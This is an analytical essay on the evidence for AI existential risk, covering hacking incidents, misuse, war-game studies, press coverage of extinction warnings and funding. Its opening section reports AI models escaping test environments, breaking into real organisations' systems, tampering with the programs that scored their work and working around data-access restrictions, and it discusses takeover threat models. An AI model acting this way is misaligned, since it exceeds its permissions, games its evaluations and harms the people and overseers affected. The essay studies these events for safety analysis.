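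Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two alignment failures. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it should stop. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do real harm for the sake of a narrow task.

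Anthropic suspected that flawed training was partly responsible, so it trained a model on 80 exercises that the model could pass by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with the program that scored its work. Anthropic's public models did not go as far in the same simulations. The experiment supports an important step in the argument that AI could take over, because it shows that ordinary training mistakes can make a model dangerous without anyone intending it. However, Anthropic had concentrated those mistakes on purpose, and another language model simulated the results of the trained model's actions.

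It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. The six runs are about 1 in 23,500 of those Anthropic searched. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs at Britain's AI Security Institute, or about one in five. The Institute had deliberately switched on internet access, while Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude *could* have obtained it. Much of the difference between the two rates may therefore come from how often the models had the opportunity to take such actions.

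People were also slow to notice. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by late July had not detected the break-ins themselves. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident from January. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as severe. In October, the company reported some milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), such as Claude working around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token.

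None of this overturns the February judgement. Bengio and colleagues' definition requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists what AI systems would have to do much better before such a catastrophe was possible: plan over long periods, hide their actions, evade oversight, gain access to real-world systems and resist being shut down. The incidents are strong evidence about access and much weaker evidence about the other abilities. They provide no evidence that an AI system could keep its own power stations and chip factories running, which RAND considered necessary for extinction.

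Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the independent AI evaluation organisation METR, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report. The public version, *Risk Report* (2026), lists as a limitation that models might be better at acting covertly than the company believes.

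Limited capability is reassuring only until models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Other researchers can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

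People who know the incidents well still disagree about what they mean. Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism", partly because its newest model had stopped, though it acknowledged that a few isolated cases can't establish a trend. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, thinks Anthropic avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck, and expects much worse if progress continues at this pace and safety doesn't get a higher priority. I think the incidents should make people more confident that capable systems will cross boundaries to finish a task. We can learn very little from them about whether such systems would try to hold on to power, and nothing about whether they would spare people if they succeeded.

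### Misuse

Criminals already use AI to attack computers. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. They used existing methods, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently. The agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

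Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate had risen about eightfold. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't show how many would have happened without it.

These attacks show that people will use AI to do harm on a large scale once it is cheap enough. The later steps towards an existential catastrophe are untested. An attacker would need to cause damage that societies couldn't repair, and stealing data from thousands of companies is far less damaging than shutting down the power grids of three continents, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

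Biological misuse could kill far more people but is much harder to study. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These precautions don't show that any novice had succeeded.

A randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested the question more directly. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of relevant but safe tasks. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those who could use AI and 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference is about one person, so the trial found no clear benefit from AI, but with so few successes in either group, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. When the researchers pooled the results for individual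 tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The result is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models. It is much less informative about late-2026 models, or about trained biologists, who might be better at judging which AI suggestions to trust. No trial can ethically test whether someone who succeeded could go on to cause a pandemic.

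### War

Researchers can't study how AI affects real nuclear crises, so they have language models play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had copies of the same model control eight fictional countries. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from a list of actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in games that began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, even when the game began in peace. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without safety training showed the most extreme behaviour.

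Newer models also escalated. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. Full-scale nuclear attacks on the other side's homeland were rare. No model ever gave way or withdrew, though they all had the option, and threats more often led the other side to escalate than to back down.

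The two experiments support only the claim that a language model may recommend or choose escalation, so the 95% is not an estimate of how often AI advice would lead to nuclear war. The models may have treated the crisis as a game or fiction, since nobody would die if they chose badly. Models played only against other models, so the results don't show whether human players would have been more cautious under the same rules. A real leader might also reject the advice. Whether a government would give a model that much influence, whether war would follow, and whether the war would be existential are separate questions.

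There is more evidence that armies will rely on AI in conventional war. In the American and Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That pace makes careful human review difficult, though it doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, since many people can check targets at the same time.

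One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. The case is therefore weak evidence about what AI itself got wrong, but better evidence that a government will use AI to fight faster. AI could become a risk factor for nuclear war if the same pressure for speed affected decisions about nuclear weapons.

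### Slow disempowerment

AI is measurably taking over some of the work that people used to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Staff presumably choose tasks they expect AI to manage, so these figures don't measure how much of the company's research AI could do. They also don't show that researchers have lost any say over what the company studies.

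The effects on society as a whole are less clear. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. They also cite early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and lead people to accept its answers without enough scrutiny. These findings could be the beginning of gradual disempowerment, or people could adapt, move to other work and keep control of their institutions, as they have after earlier waves of automation.

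Researchers have no agreed way to tell these futures apart, partly because work on losing control often doesn't define control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out this gap and argues that people can lose control without AI gaining it, if AI disrupts society enough. A measure of AI's power would miss that kind of loss.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes "passively ceding control" in its definition of loss of control. But the early signs it suggests tracking, such as whether AI systems can copy themselves, resist shutdown or improve their own software, mostly concern systems that escape or undermine control. A laboratory can test resistance to shutdown by trying to switch a system off, but it has no comparable test for whether a country's voters still influence their government.

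Counting the company decisions that AI makes, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest, wouldn't show whether people could go back to making those decisions themselves. Withdrawing the AI for a week to see how well people coped would be more informative, but few companies would volunteer, and those most dependent on AI would have the strongest reason to refuse.

### How much an early step says about the endpoint

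Evidence about human extinction has to come from the steps that would precede it. Suppose a pathway to extinction has four steps, and each has a 50% chance of happening once the previous ones have. The chance of extinction by that pathway is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If an incident proves that the first step has happened, the chance doubles to 12.5%. But if people already thought the first step was 90% likely, proving it raises the chance only from 11.25% to 12.5%. People who already expected something like an alarming incident may therefore have reason to change their estimate only slightly when it happens.

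The calculation assumes that the incident provides no evidence about the later steps, which may be wrong. If a model easily escapes a well-built test environment, people should also be less confident in the next layer of defence. An escape through a connection that someone left open is weaker evidence against that layer. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw while Anthropic's used an open path, so the OpenAI incident gives more reason to doubt later defences.

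The amount of evidence for each pathway also depends on how easy it is to collect. A company can run a hacking test thousands of times and search the transcripts automatically, but a biology trial needs laboratories, volunteers and months of work. Gradual disempowerment, in which a society slowly loses influence over its institutions, leaves no transcripts to search. AI hacking will therefore probably keep producing more incident reports, even if gradual disempowerment is more likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

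## What happens when one account of the end dominates

On 8 September 2026, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused the company and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). A similar warning from Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, reached about 6 million, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). A week after Coxon's posts, *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that public attention to AI risk had surged, and that it grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

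### What the September warnings claimed

*Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reproduces posts in which Coxon warned of extinction. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives admit this fear in private but soften it for the press. He gave no probability, and he was reporting his colleagues' beliefs rather than making his own forecast.

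Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his reply that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans".

Paul Christiano made a different claim on 9 September, when he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" but never mentioned extinction. He came closest when he wrote that "most people could die" if humanity permanently lost control of a superintelligence.

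| Who | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | None given |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | The next ten years | More than 10% |
| Christiano | People irreversibly lose control of AI | One year | 4% |
| Christiano | People irreversibly lose control of AI | Three years | 15% |

Christiano argued that AI might soon automate AI research. Better AI would speed up the research that improves it, and the field could make more algorithmic progress in the six months after full automation than in roughly the past nine years. He also argued that companies train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. Both arguments concern loss of control. He didn't explain why most people might then die, or claim that everyone would.

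The press turned at least one claim about loss of control into a claim about extinction when Chivers presented Christiano's statement as support for a "human extinction warning". The headline of *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, was more faithful, since it mentioned loss of control and the possible deaths of most people. In October, Coxon and other former AI company researchers testified to New York City Council, and Gioino (2026) put loss of control in the headline *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*. The press didn't invent the extinction warning, though, because Coxon and Hubinger had both said that AI could kill everyone.

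In 2023 Christiano thought that about half of AI takeovers would kill most people. If he still thinks so, and if loss of control means roughly the same as takeover, his 15% estimate for loss of control within three years implies about a 7.5% chance that most people die in that time. His estimate for extinction would be lower still.

The dates are also easy to confuse. "By the end of the decade" means a little over four years, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years is only about 4% by the end of 2030. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, reported that AI could exterminate humanity "within the decade", which could mean either. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, objects that this kind of retelling drops Coxon's "could" and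 keeps only the date.

Researchers added to the vagueness too. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what could possibly be similarly bad. Bostrom and Ord's answer is any other permanent loss of humanity's future, but few people who saw the September posts would have known this answer.

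By November, Christiano had said on a podcast that, without a slowdown, there was a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). This is a forecast of what AI could do, and a system might never use that ability, so the chance of losing control could be much lower.

### How the press answered "but how?"

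News organisations soon tried to explain how AI could kill everyone. Scribner described two broad routes, in which people either use AI as a weapon or lose control of it. Israel Hayom (2026) gave a similar account and separated extinction from lesser catastrophes, such as cyberattacks that cut off electricity and banking. In its version of losing control, a misaligned system secretly spreads a biological weapon because killing people is a step towards its goal.

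A weapon and a motive explain how a catastrophe might start, but not why nobody would survive it. RAND's researchers could not determine whether a catastrophe caused by pathogens would leave no survivors.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh offered five scenarios in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* In the first, a superintelligence uses a method that people can't imagine. In the second, it turns everything into paperclips. Walsh objects that the paperclip story confuses intelligence with power, because a machine trying to cover the planet with factories would need planning permission and face lawsuits and protesters. This objection is good against a system that has to act through existing institutions, but much weaker against one that has already taken control of them.

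Others rejected the whole subject. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, quote Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who advises OpenAI on risk, calling the arguments "sci-fi" that helps AI companies recruit. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), some people saw Hubinger's post as marketing because it appeared weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. A financial motive is a reason to check a claim carefully, but it doesn't make the claim false, and it doesn't explain why Geoffrey Hinton, who doesn't work for Anthropic, has put the chance of extinction by AI at 10 to 20%.

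Coxon also wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* replied that people were also burning fossil fuels and fighting a war that involved the country with the world's largest nuclear arsenal. Who is right depends on whether the danger in question is extinction or a smaller catastrophe. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, but only about half as likely to kill a tenth of humanity.

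### Why a detailed story seems likely

A vivid story can distort people's judgement even if every sentence in it is plausible. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

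Professional forecasters made this mistake too. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The average estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made the story easier to believe, although it added a second event that had to happen.

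Readers may think an extinction story is likely because each of its steps is likely, even when the whole story probably won't happen. Suppose an AI system acquires a harmful goal, escapes its developers, obtains a laboratory, makes a deadly germ, and uses it to kill everyone. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones have, the chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

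Davila Montenegro warns that multiplying guessed probabilities can mislead when the uncertainties are linked. If all five steps depended mainly on whether the AI system was much more capable than people, they might nearly always succeed or fail together. Someone who gave each step an 80% chance on its own could then reasonably give the whole story a chance of almost 80%. But it would be inconsistent to think the story more likely than its least likely step.

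People also make this mistake less often when asked for counts instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked some people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group a higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% did. Forecasters could likewise imagine 100 possible futures and count those in which AI kills everyone, then count those in which it does so with a germ.

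### Why unlisted dangers seem unlikely

People also underestimate whatever a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. It had branches for causes such as the battery and the fuel system, and a final branch for "all other problems". People attributed about 8% of failures to that final branch. The researchers then showed another group the same diagram with several branches removed. The removed causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake.

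Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained this by proposing that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of "support", meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If *s*(A) is the support for A and *s*(B) the support for its alternative B, the judged probability of A is

P(A) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

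Breaking a description into parts usually increases its total support, because the parts remind people of possibilities they had overlooked. Suppose someone assumes that humanity has died out and asks whether an AI takeover was the cause. If the takeover has a support of 6 and "something else" has 4, the judged probability of a takeover is 6/10, or 60%. Now suppose "something else" is split into engineered germs, nuclear war and unknown dangers, with supports of 3, 2 and 2. The takeover's probability falls to 6/13, or about 46%, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

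Listing causes separately can raise people's estimates of a probability, but it doesn't always make them more accurate. Tversky and Koehler asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. Students who instead judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave figures that added up to 73%, closer to the true 92%. But separating unnatural deaths into accidents, murders and others raised the total from 32% to 53%, further from the true 8%. Newspapers that list five ways AI could kill everyone may therefore correct readers' estimates that were too low, or inflate ones that were already too high.

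Small risks also add up. If ten independent routes to extinction each have a 2% chance this century, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Someone who dismissed each route because 2% seemed small would miss a total risk larger than Ord's figure for all existential risks combined.

The same reader can make both mistakes. Someone who knows one detailed story may overestimate how likely that story is and still underestimate the chance of extinction, because the other routes seem vague. Researchers show some awareness of this, since "other" had a higher median than any named scenario in the 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers. Kauk's language models had no "other" option and chose rogue AI almost every time.

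Walsh orders his five scenarios from vague to precise and argues that the precise ones are more probable. He may be right, since he has separate reasons for doubting that superintelligence is near. But people would tend to rank the scenarios this way even if the unimaginable method were the most likely, because they can't picture it. According to Torres (2026) in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, one of the questions that shape a society's mood is whether people have discovered every way humanity could die. The late discovery of the danger from mirror bacteria suggests that they haven't.

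### Whether extinction stories distract people

Critics often complain that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions about jobs and loans. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, using three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms, or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms. Participants also worried much more about present harms than about extinction.

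This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, because Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned what participants read and used large samples. However, participants saw the headlines only briefly, whereas in September 2026 people read about extinction for weeks. A survey respondent can also report being very worried about both extinction and bias, but a newspaper has only one front page and a parliament has limited time to debate new laws.

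Research on other risks suggests that this difference matters. Some psychologists had proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new fear displaces an old one. Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same British residents before and during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that concern about climate change had not fallen. Matthew Sisco and colleagues (2023) also found that worry about one danger did not reduce worry about the other, but that people paid less attention to climate change as they paid more to the pandemic. Extinction by AI could likewise crowd nuclear war out of the news and the political agenda, even if people said they were just as afraid of nuclear war when asked. Hoes and Gilardi compared only dangers from AI, so their experiments can't show whether this happens.

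Extinction stories might even help people who care mainly about other harms. Merchant (2026) doesn't believe that AI will exterminate humanity, but writes in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* that the idea may strengthen the movement against big technology companies. After Coxon's posts, US Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Such a bill might slow the spread of harmful products, but it would not by itself fix a biased system that a bank already uses.

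Hearing the case for one danger can change people's minds about that danger. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard lecture in March 2026. Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes. He then discussed it for 35 minutes with Kestin, a physicist, who raised objections, and took audience questions. Before and after the event, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies continued largely unimpeded.

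| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The change in the median looks large because participants chose from seven wide ranges, and the median moved from one range to the next. The mean rose by only about six percentage points. Of the 89 participants, 54 didn't change their estimate, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

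Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but two people are far too few to show that experts were harder to persuade. Participants also became more confident, newcomers most of all, although about an hour of discussion had given them no way to check whether their new estimates were better.

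The audience had chosen to attend a lecture about a book with an alarming title, and its starting median was ten times that of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey. About 180 people attended, but the results cover only the 89 who answered both times. Forty people answered only the first survey, and their views might have changed differently. There was no comparison group, the speaker was one of the study's authors, and some participants may have felt pressure to agree with the talk. The survey had no separate questions about nuclear war or pandemics, so it can't show whether those risks became less important to people who had just heard about AI.

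### Where the money goes

Money is a better test of crowding out than worry, because the same dollar can't pay for two projects. In *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), Benjamin Todd estimated spending by donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. In 2019 these donors gave roughly as much to reduce risks from AI (about 40 million dollars) as to biosecurity (about 41 million). They gave about 11 million to all other global catastrophic risks combined, including nuclear war.

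Work on nuclear risk depended more on traditional foundations, above all the MacArthur Foundation, the field's biggest private donor. MacArthur's announcement in 2021 that it would wind down its nuclear programme therefore left a large funding gap. Meanwhile, work on AI risk gained new backers, including the British government, which in 2023 set aside 100 million pounds for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute.

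The timing of MacArthur's decision and its reasons suggest that AI did not take the money from nuclear work, although the totals alone might give that impression. The foundation made the decision more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, after an outside evaluation found no clear path to the programme's main goal of ending the production of material for nuclear weapons. In 2025, four years after the decision, MacArthur did help launch a $500 million initiative on AI, but it is mainly about AI's effects on areas such as work, education and democracy.

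Biosecurity also had setbacks that were not caused by donors preferring AI. In 2021 the American government proposed spending about 65 billion dollars on preparing for pandemics, but Congress provided very little of it. The FTX Future Fund, a new donor to work on both AI and pandemics, collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange that paid for it.

Concern about AI may still have made these losses harder to repair. A donor who might have replaced MacArthur could have decided that AI was more urgent, and a young researcher who might have studied arms control could have taken a job in AI safety. Showing this would require knowing what those people would otherwise have done, which can't be learned from the totals. So far, the evidence suggests that the timing of the nuclear decline was more likely a coincidence than an effect of concern about AI, but it does little to explain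 why so few donors came forward afterwards.

Private donations are also only a small part of the funding. The American government alone spends about 2.5 billion dollars a year on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and materials, many times what all the world's foundations spend on nuclear risk. A foundation's withdrawal matters mostly for work that governments won't pay for, such as independent criticism of their nuclear policies. Some international bodies have very little money from any source. Ord notes in *The Precipice* that the convention banning biological weapons had an annual budget of 1.4 million dollars, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

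### A narrow field and a narrow set of dangers

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the problem starts before funders allocate money, because a small and unrepresentative group of researchers had built its own view of a good future into the field's definitions. They criticised this "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk, in which a good future means a vast and technologically advanced civilisation, and the worst loss is failing to reach it. People with other values might be just as worried about extinction, but would disagree about which other futures count as catastrophes.

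Cremer and Kemp also thought the field paid too much attention to dramatic hazards, such as a hostile superintelligence, and too little to the weaknesses that turn a hazard into a disaster. A society with fragile food supplies and distrusted institutions is vulnerable to many hazards. Someone who studies one hazard at a time can easily overlook such weaknesses because they aren't specific to any of them. Cremer and Kemp recommended drawing on more disciplines, keeping the study of extinction separate from judgements about what makes a future good, and giving ordinary people a say in which risks are acceptable.

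They had another reason to want outsiders involved. Someone who believes nearly all the value in history lies in the far future may accept extreme measures now, such as constant surveillance, to make that future a little more likely, and the people who would live under that surveillance might reasonably want a vote on it.

Their criticism is strongest where it explains blind spots such as mirror bacteria. But the scientists who analysed that danger succeeded because many of them specialised in synthetic biology or immunity, so the case supports a wider range of experts rather than fewer. The critique also doesn't show that the field overestimates AI, since a more representative group might rank AI lower or might keep it at the top and add several other dangers. The field has also become less uniform since 2021. At the 2026 leaders' summit, more people wanted extra work on human coups than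 on takeover by misaligned AI.

### The case for concentrating on AI

Concentrating on one risk can produce results that a general interest in the end of the world would not. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and it had done so by 2011. A small community worked on this one measurable problem for years, using the same telescopes and methods. AI safety has no list of objects to complete, but it also has technical problems that take years to learn, and a researcher who switched every year between alignment, biosecurity and nuclear strategy would probably contribute little to any of them.

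A second argument is that the largest risk deserves the most work. If Ord's estimates are right, AI is three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics and a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war. But the size of a risk doesn't show how much an extra dollar would reduce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and pandemics have a 3% chance. If spending another $10 million on AI would cut its risk by a hundredth, and spending the same money on pandemics would cut theirs by a twentieth, the reduction would be 0.1 percentage points for AI and 0.15 for pandemics. Pandemics would be the better choice until the cheapest ways to reduce that risk had been funded.

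The urgency of a risk may matter more than its size. Christiano's estimate of 15% over three years gives anyone who accepts it a strong reason to spend money on AI now and return to other dangers later, while the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 does not. Even someone who accepts Christiano's estimate would have to consider the harm of delay, because arms control experts who lose their funding will find other careers, and a foundation can't train replacements in the middle of a nuclear crisis.

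AI may also drive the other risks, in which case working on AI would help with all of them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that when journalists privately asked AI leaders which AI risk worried them most, almost all named a deadly germ that someone might create with AI's help. Coxon's posts drew attention to superintelligence two months later. If the AI leaders are right, keeping dangerous models away from terrorists is a form of biosecurity.

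The same answer weakens the case for concentrating on AI *takeover*, because better alignment would do little to stop a terrorist who had an obedient model. AI also has little to do with supervolcanoes, or with a nuclear war started by a faulty radar.

A funder who is convinced that AI is the greatest danger could still sustain research on other dangers at little cost. Paying a group like the one that warned about mirror bacteria to look for the next overlooked danger would cost a tiny fraction of the money that now goes to AI.
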